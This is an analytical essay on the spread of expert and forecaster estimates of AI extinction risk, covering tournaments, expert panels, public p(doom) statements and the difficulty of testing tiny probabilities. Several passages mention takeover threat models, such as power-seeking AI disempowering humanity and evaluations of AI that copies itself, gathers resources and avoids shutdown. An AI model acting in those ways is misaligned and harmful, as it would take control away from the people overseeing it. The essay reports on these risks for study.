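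A few people account for much of the range. The base-10 log-odds of the non-zero answers run from −11 to about 1. Dropping the lowest and highest 5% of these answers, about eight people at each end, narrows the range from 12 to about 6. Most of that reduction comes from the bottom, where the odds of the eight lowest answers span a factor of 100,000. At the top, the odds at 37% and 92% differ by a factor of only about 20.

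### Disagreement within groups

A decision-maker who relied on only one kind of expert in the tournament wouldn't have narrowed the range much, because estimates within the same group differed far more than the groups' medians did.

Superforecasters' nonzero answers for 2100 ranged from 10^-11 to 92%, a factor of about 100 billion, and six answers were exactly zero. Trusting only superforecasters would therefore still leave almost the whole range of estimates. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers several factors of ten below their colleagues', and the others were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The factor of eight between the two groups' medians is small compared with the spread within each group.

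| Estimates of AI extinction by 2100 | Range | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of superforecasters and AI experts | 0.38% to 3% | 0.9 |
| 5th to 95th percentile of individuals, without zeros | One in a million to 37% | 5.8 |
| All individuals, without zeros | 10^-11 to 92% | 12.1 |
| All individuals | 0 to 92% | Infinite |

The fifteen general existential-risk experts were an exception, since their answers for 2100 differed only by a factor of 10 to 100. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the group is small and has the same selection problem as the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026.

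Answers for 2030 varied even more than answers for 2100, although forecasting eight years ahead ought to be easier than forecasting 78. Among the AI experts, the 2030 answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The spread is probably so wide because most participants thought extinction by 2030 extremely improbable, and people have little practice in telling one chance in a hundred thousand from one in a billion, so two forecasters who both think "almost certainly not" can easily give numbers that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

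### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a smaller follow-up that the Institute ran in April and May 2023, with more contact between participants. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to answer above 10%. Recruitment for the concerned group began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists, and members of the two groups met in pairs on video calls every two weeks.

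The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition excludes futures in which humans lose control to AI but remain numerous and rich, so it is closer to extinction than to disempowerment.

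| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The Institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their medians doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The fact that the gap persisted after eight weeks of debate is more informative. The concerned group's median fell, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers' growing attention to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

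By the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%. The sceptics' answers still differed by a factor of 20,000, compared with a factor of about 170 between the two groups' medians. One sceptic's estimate had risen only because they corrected a typing error. When answers have six or seven zeros after the decimal point, one such error could greatly change the lowest estimate.

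Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible causes of the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the two sides having failed to understand each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The organisers and participants suggested about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The sceptics would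 have raised their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if METR found such abilities, but they thought the chance of that was about 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that shows why even an informative question may leave people far apart. Someone who puts the risk at 25% identifies a development that has a 20% chance of happening. It would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because they average to the original estimate:

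0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25

Even after the reassuring development, this person's estimate would be about 50 times the sceptics' final median.

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

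Some of the low estimates of AI extinction risk therefore depend on the 2100 deadline. A sceptic who answers 0.1% may expect things to go badly later, or to go badly without everyone dying, so the number is of limited use for decisions about protection that would last for centuries. But the two sides disagreed about more than timing. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the other side's was 32%, so they also disagreed about disasters that many people would survive.

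The remaining cause was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. This group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

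A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that the outcome counts heavily against the concerned side. In this reader's view, if a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, who would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%, it probably isn't strong enough to trust. Another commenter suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can point out that nothing similar has ever happened. The first argument would be stronger if the forecasting records covered similar questions, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, a period over which it is usually safe to assume that things change slowly.

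### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament and its follow-up are more than three years old. The Institute collects newer forecasts through a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts answer new questions in regular waves, along with a group of superforecasters and members of the public.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked about catastrophes caused directly by AI, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered separately for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

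| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians, so they can't extend the range of individual answers. The median forecast for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which shows how much one assumption can matter. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action before one killed a tenth of humanity.

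Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median is below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without any assumption about speed. The difference could easily be due to which experts were chosen, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure came from only 30 people, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern.

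The probability of the rapid scenario matters more now than it did in 2022. In the previous wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed. This pace makes the slow scenario harder to rely on, though it doesn't establish that AI will match the best humans at everything by 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* explains that the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, dealt with the benefits of AI. That wave therefore did not update the catastrophe forecasts.

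Comparing the panel's answers with the break-even probability for extinction requires a guess at what share of AI catastrophes would kill everyone. Dividing the 2022 medians for extinction by those for catastrophe gives an estimate of 18% to 25%, but this method is crude, and those forecasters were not the people on the panel. With that share, the panel's 2% for slow AI progress implies an extinction probability of 0.4% to 0.5%, and its 10% for rapid progress implies 1.8% to 2.5%. The measure in the worked example breaks even at 1.25%, so it would be worth buying if progress is rapid but not if it is slow.

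## Public statements by prominent people, and the range of all sources combined

The upper end of the working interval, 0.999, exceeds the highest answer in the 2022 tournament, 92%. It comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety. Altchek reports in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us* that Yampolskiy puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 99.9%.

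People in the field call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Many speakers also give no time frame. The table lists statements by ten people, from most to least worried.

| Person and year | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
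|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | About 1 | AI "killing literally everyone" | None | Someone builds the AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% | Human extinction | "Long-term" | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Above 50% as a personal view, otherwise 10–20% | "Existential threat" | None | None |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
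| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None | None |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "10% or 20%" | AI "will end humanity" | None | None |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
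| David Thorstad, 2021 | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None |
| Yann LeCun, 2026 | No number | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None | None |

### Outcomes and deadlines

Hubinger's statement is the easiest to interpret. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), agreed with him about the danger. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his estimate as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about self-improving systems leading to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

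Ten per cent sounds moderate beside the tournament's 95th percentile of 37%, but Hubinger's deadline is much closer. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105

In Grilo's analysis, the 95th percentile of the tournament's answers is 0.593% a year, so Hubinger's minimum estimate, expressed as an annual risk, is higher than about 95% of them. If Hubinger's annual figure applied for the tournament's 78 years, the total risk would be 56%, though he may expect most of the danger to fall within a short period.

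Most of the others left the outcome vague. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That could mean anything from extinction to a permanent dictatorship. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both descriptions could cover outcomes other than extinction, so each number is only an upper limit on the speaker's probability of extinction.

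Estimates depend heavily on the outcome in question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, thought there was a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. Some lists combine these answers into a single figure of 50%. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said in 2023 that there was a 2% chance of the AI race playing a central part in human extinction. By October 2026 his answer was 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said about 20% when an interviewer asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100.

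Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, usually puts the risk at 10% to 20%. In 2024 he said that he actually thought it was above 50%, and he gives the lower figure to allow for the opinions of less worried people. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Musk's estimate relies partly on Hinton's. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* quotes Musk as saying, "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%".

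Averaging these statements would therefore count some judgements more than once. Deference also hides disagreement. If every expert moved their estimate halfway towards the others, the range of estimates would shrink even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

### Near-certainty that depends on a condition

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of dated estimates, lists Yudkowsky's view as "~1". He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that humanity cannot yet build superhuman AI and survive. In a video, Hinton attributed 99.999% confidence to him, but the website for Yudkowsky's book says that five nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence".

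Sources also report different figures for Yampolskiy. Altchek gives 99.9%, Axios 99.99% and TechRadar 99.999999%. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host introduces him as being at "99.99 and many more nines" and then asks for the probability that superintelligence will destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replies that controlling it indefinitely is like building a perpetual motion machine. He also describes several bad futures, including some in which people live on like animals in a zoo, so his near-certainty may partly concern loss of control rather than extinction. The working interval uses 99.9% because it is the lowest of the three figures and Altchek explicitly applies it to extinction.

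Both men are predicting what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, so their numbers are conditional, like the answers to the "extremely bad" question. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 99.9% if superintelligence is built, but also see a 30% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it, and expect no extinction from AI if they do. That person's overall probability would be about 70%, well below the upper end of the working interval.

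The website of Yudkowsky's book gives a related reason against using single p(doom) numbers. One person may estimate 95% because they think nothing can prevent catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. In the worked example, the two would agree about p, but only the second might think a carefully chosen measure is well worth taking.

### A very low estimate built from six steps

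Thorstad, a philosopher, gave his estimate in a review of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the report, Carlsmith considers whether AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He splits the question into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the reviewers' probabilities.

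| Step | Thorstad | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans strategically becomes possible and affordable | 75% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 20% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 0.1% | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 30% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.5% | 40% |
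| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 5% |

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the third and fifth steps. Carlsmith's probability is 400 times Thorstad's on the third and 80 times on the fifth, a combined factor of 32,000. If Thorstad adopted those two numbers and kept his other four, his estimate would rise to about 0.7%. Someone who strongly doubts just two steps can reach an estimate as small as Thorstad's original one by multiplying the probabilities, without having a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

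The chain also makes the answer fragile, because an overconfident number at either step distorts the product. Thorstad remains doubtful, however, and argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the fear of power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith's own estimate later rose to above 10%, and another reviewer, Soares, was at 77% or more. The reviewers had read the same report and were answering the same question with the same deadline, so differences in definition can't explain the wide gap between them. But all their answers concern permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI, so they can be put in the same interval as the tournament's answers only if the decision-maker is prepared to mix different outcomes.

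### How LeCun acquired a number

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, usually has the lowest estimate on published lists. In 2026 he told Axios that any estimate is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". An older, better-known comparison, "less likely than an asteroid", appears in the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

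In April 2024, TechRadar turned this into "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", without quoting LeCun, and referred readers to a list for more estimates. At least one later list gives his p(doom) as "<0.01%" and cites TechRadar.

The conversion loses most of the content, though it isn't false. If the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is about one in a million, LeCun's comparison puts AI below 0.0001%, a hundred times lower than the printed limit. His nuclear comparison allows a much higher probability. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a median of 0.074%, and a nuclear holocaust that some people survive must be more likely than one that kills everybody. LeCun's upper limit can move by a factor of several hundred depending on which comparison a reader converts and whose estimate of the other danger they use,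 and neither comparison provides a lower limit.

The software engineer Grady Booch made a comparison that is even harder to convert. He said doom was about as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner, surely meaning only that the idea is absurd. Lists record his answer as roughly 0%. But a room contains more than 10^26 oxygen molecules, so the literal probability is a decimal point followed by more than 10^25 zeros. If a decision-maker accepted that figure as an estimate, the gap in log-odds would grow from 14 to more than 10^25.

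People can miscopy even plain numbers. AI Impacts lists James Fodor's 2020 estimate of the probability that AI will permanently dominate humanity as 0.0005, or 0.05%. Hadshar lists it as 0.0005%. One of the two is wrong by a factor of a hundred, probably because someone misread a fraction as a percentage or the reverse.

Other public figures rule out only a probability of zero. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero", which is consistent with both 10^-11 and 0.999. Some speakers may also exaggerate for strategic reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun has accused AI executives of having a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful.

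### The combined interval

The next table compares the public statements with the surveys and the tournament. The median for the public statements covers the nine people in the first table who gave numbers. It is weak evidence of expert opinion, because those nine are famous, outspoken or both.

| Source | Lowest answer | Lowest above zero | Median | Highest | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
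| AI Impacts surveys, 2016–2023 | 0 | Not published | 5% | At least 50% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | "Long run" |
| Tournament, 2022 | 0 | 10^-11 | 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts | 92% | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 |
| Public statements, 2021–2026 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | About 20% | 99.9% | Varies | Mostly none |

Some lists also put the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, but this doesn't change the combined range because the tournament and the surveys already contain zeros. Across all sources, the estimates run from 0 to 0.999. The working interval excludes the zeros and runs from 10^-11 to 0.999.

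One person's answer sets each end of this range. The upper end is Yampolskiy's, because Yudkowsky's "~1" isn't an exact figure. Without the two of them, it would fall to 92%, the answer of one tournament participant. The lower end is the smallest positive answer from a superforecaster, and the next smallest could be anywhere up to about one in a million. If the range starts at 0 instead, removing one person wouldn't change the lower end, because seven people in the tournament and an unknown number in the surveys answered 0.

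The two ends of the interval also come from different questions. The lower end, 10^-11, concerns extinction by 2100, while the upper end, 0.999, has no fixed date and depends on someone building superintelligence. No single question has produced both estimates. The table recomputes the interval under stricter rules, leaving out zeros except in the first row.

| Answers admitted | Interval | Width | Gap in log-odds |
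|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, with zeros | 0 to 0.999 | 0.999 | Infinite |
| All answers above zero | 10^-11 to 0.999 | Just under 0.999 | 14 |
| The same, with Yampolskiy at 99.999999% | 10^-11 to 0.99999999 | Just under 1 | 19 |
| Extinction by 2100 only | 10^-11 to 0.92 | 0.92 | 12.1 |
| No public statements | 10^-11 to at least 0.92 | At least 0.92 | At least 12.1 |
| Tournament, 5th to 95th percentile | One in a million to 0.37 | 0.37 | 5.8 |
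| Medians of the two main tournament groups | 0.0038 to 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.9 |
| Medians of all groups | 0.0038 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The row for extinction by 2100 contains only tournament answers, and adding Hubinger's estimate would not change its range. In the row without public statements, the upper end is uncertain because AI Impacts has not reported its highest answer. If one respondent in its surveys entered 100%, the interval would reach 1 even without Yampolskiy's estimate. The last row includes the 25% median of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

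Excluding the public statements and counting only estimates for one outcome and one deadline therefore narrows the range surprisingly little, because the tournament's estimates alone already run from near zero to near certainty.

Every interval in the table contains 1.25%, the break-even probability in the worked example, so none of them settles whether to buy the measure at a cost of 100 lives. But the range of disputed prices differs widely between intervals. It runs from 80 cents to about 80 billion dollars with the working interval, from roughly 80,000 dollars to 30 billion dollars with the tournament's 5th to 95th percentile, and from about 300 million to 2.4 billion dollars with the medians of the tournament's two main groups.

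Adding nines to the highest estimate barely changes this calculation. Raising Yampolskiy's estimate from 99.9% to 99.999999% widens the gap in log-odds by five units, but increases the expected number of lives the measure saves only from 7,992 to just under 8,000.

### Why more respondents mean a wider range

A new answer widens a group's range if it falls outside that range, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The range can therefore grow as more people are asked, even if opinion in the wider population stays the same.

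Suppose that experts' log-odds follow a bell curve as broad as the tournament's, with 5.8 units between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The range among ten experts drawn at random would then average about 5.4 units, compared with about 8.8 for a hundred experts and 11.4 for a thousand. The tournament's 156 answers above zero have a range of 12.1 units, while the bell curve predicts a little over 9, so real opinions are more extreme at the edges than this model assumes.

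Rare views also need a large group before they are likely to appear. Say that one expert in 200 puts extinction above 99%. The chance that a random group of n experts includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.995^n

The chance of at least one 99% answer is about 13% among the tournament's 29 AI experts and about 56% among all 163 participants who answered the question. Among the 2,704 researchers who answered the "extremely bad" question in 2023, at least one such answer is practically certain. The absence of a 99% answer from the tournament is therefore weak evidence that such views are less common among experts than assumed here.

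The range widens more slowly as more people answer. If the next participant comes from the same population as the 156 who gave positive answers, each of the 157 is equally likely to have given the lowest or the highest answer. The new participant therefore has a 2 in 157 chance, about 1.3%, of extending the range (ignoring ties). But people who compile lists of p(doom) values don't sample at random. They can draw on anyone who speaks in public, and an estimate of 99.999999% is more likely to make headlines than another 15%.

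Old statements also widen the range, because lists seldom drop them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is still listed at 5% to 50%, an answer he gave in 2011. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. A decision-maker who counts every published number would include both of his estimates, although he no longer held the first.

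As a random sample grows, its 5th and 95th percentiles settle near those of the whole population, so a wide gap between them reflects real disagreement rather than the number of people asked. The distance between the lowest and highest answers reflects both disagreement and the number of people asked. A decision-maker who asks one expert gets an interval of zero width and can act at once, while one who asks that expert and 999 others may get something like the working interval, despite having more information.

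## Tests of whether the extreme answers can be trusted

A decision-maker could discard one end of the range with good evidence that the people who gave those answers were wrong or did not mean what they wrote. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment on how people report small probabilities and from tournament forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the tournament's participants. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Institute then showed the same group a list of events with known probabilities, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill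 in X in "a 1 in X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The estimate for AI extinction fell by 5.8 units of log-odds, the same as the gap between the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles. In the worked example, that lowers the protective measure's maximum value from 160 lives to 0.0003 lives, or from $1.6 billion to about $2,700. But the ratio between the two risks hardly changed, with AI extinction 40% as likely as extinction from any cause in one version and 50% as likely in the other. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how the two risks compared, but almost no view of how large either was.

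The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. People mostly see percentages used for events with chances between 5% and 95%, such as election results, so answering in percentages may raise their estimates. Answering in odds may lower them, because people know "1 in a million" from lotteries. Seeing lightning deaths in the list of examples may also lower them. Everyone had answered in percentages first, and some may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

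The "1 in X" format can also mislead readers, who may take the bigger number for the bigger risk when comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results suggested a cleaner test, which would show one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds. If answers fell only in the first group, the examples would be responsible, and if they fell only in the second, the format would be.

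When the Institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depend on which examples are listed, so 1 in 30 million is not obviously a better measure of what the public believes than 2%.

Examples of other risks can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. However, most people have some idea whether stings kill more people than lightning does, and nobody has comparable experience of AI extinction.

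Nobody knows whether experts and superforecasters would change their answers as much as the public did. Karger said in September 2024 that the Institute had not tested this, and no one appears to have published such a test since. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. One tournament result supports this. Experts and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so answering in percentages did not stop them from giving small numbers.

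Still, a much smaller effect could change a decision. The AI experts' median of 3% would fall below the break-even probability of 1.25% if a new format cut it by more than a factor of 2.4.

AI Impacts thinks it is too early to discount survey answers on the basis of this experiment. Its *FAQ* points out that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the smaller numbers to be more reliable. It also argues that people who think hard about AI risk should come across other rare events, yet they give probabilities similar to or higher than those from people who have thought about it little. That argument is weak, since worry about AI may have led them to think about it. The other two points are sound, but they are also reasons not to discount the low answers, because without a test of accuracy there is no reason to prefer either format.

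Researchers can run such a test on risks whose frequency they know. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, is leading an experiment that compares ways of asking people about low and middling probabilities. By September 2024, some ways had produced more accurate answers than others among the first few hundred people, though Karger did not know if that would hold up. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from 2025, still listed its methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. A method that works well for lightning might still fail for AI extinction, which has no past frequency to check against.

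### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Some concerned AI progress, which both groups had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
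| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because all of them resulted from the same improvement in language models. If they are counted as a single surprise of average size, the experts' probability is about 3 times the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

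The experts' advantage may also reflect general optimism about technology, because their forecasts for climate technology were more optimistic than the superforecasters' and less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

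The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. That is some reason to trust the tournament's estimates over the public's 2% or 1 in 30 million.

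Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This limits what a good short-run record can show about extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero and still have a good record until extinction happened.

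The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk, none of them statistically significant. The test could have missed a weak relationship in either direction, because participants were required to answer only a random selection of the short-run questions, which made each person's accuracy score noisy.

Other evidence is mixed. Another reader of the Institute's announcement noted that some of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample of people who influence one another. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked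 forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every subject. So expertise can help over decades, at least for slow changes that have happened before.

The next wave of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

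### How to test one in a million

Very small probabilities are hard to confirm even when forecasts resolve quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of n unrelated events a probability of one in a million, and none of them happens. If the true probability of each event were q, the chance of seeing no events would be

(1 − q)^n

To rule out a given q at the usual 95% confidence level, this chance must be no more than 0.05. For small q, that takes about 3/q forecasts.

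| Claim about the events' true probability | Forecasts needed, with no event occurring |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 10^-11 | About 300 billion |

Even if all 38 resolved questions had been about rare events, and none of those events had happened, the results would have shown only that such events have a probability below about 7.6%. The calculation also assumes that skill carries over from one event to another, but three million correct forecasts about lightning would not establish anyone's skill at predicting what AI will do.

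Extreme claims are easier to refute. If a forecaster gives a hundred unrelated events one chance in a million each and one of them happens, the forecaster was almost certainly wrong. Human survival past a given date would likewise be strong evidence against a 99.9% estimate of extinction by that date. Yampolskiy's estimate, however, has no such date and applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Extinction would be strong evidence against an estimate of 10^-11, but nobody would be left to correct it.

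The same problem distorts forecasting contests. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the search for a reliable combined estimate of existential risk, mentions forecasters who joke about betting low on extinction because they will get no score if everyone dies. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which many contests use, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability p receives ln(1 − p) if humanity survives. If that is the only case in which anyone collects a score, the best answer is 0, whatever the forecaster believes. The tournament's reciprocal scoring avoided this for dates after 2030, but rewarded forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts.

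The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster can have a good record and still greatly overestimate rare events. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. A second does too, except that it never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster has the better score, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

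Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, so luck in the choice of events obscures the small difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, their forecasts would differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. An evaluator would then need very roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. That is far fewer than a trillion but still hundreds of times the tournament's 172 questions, so the objection still holds.

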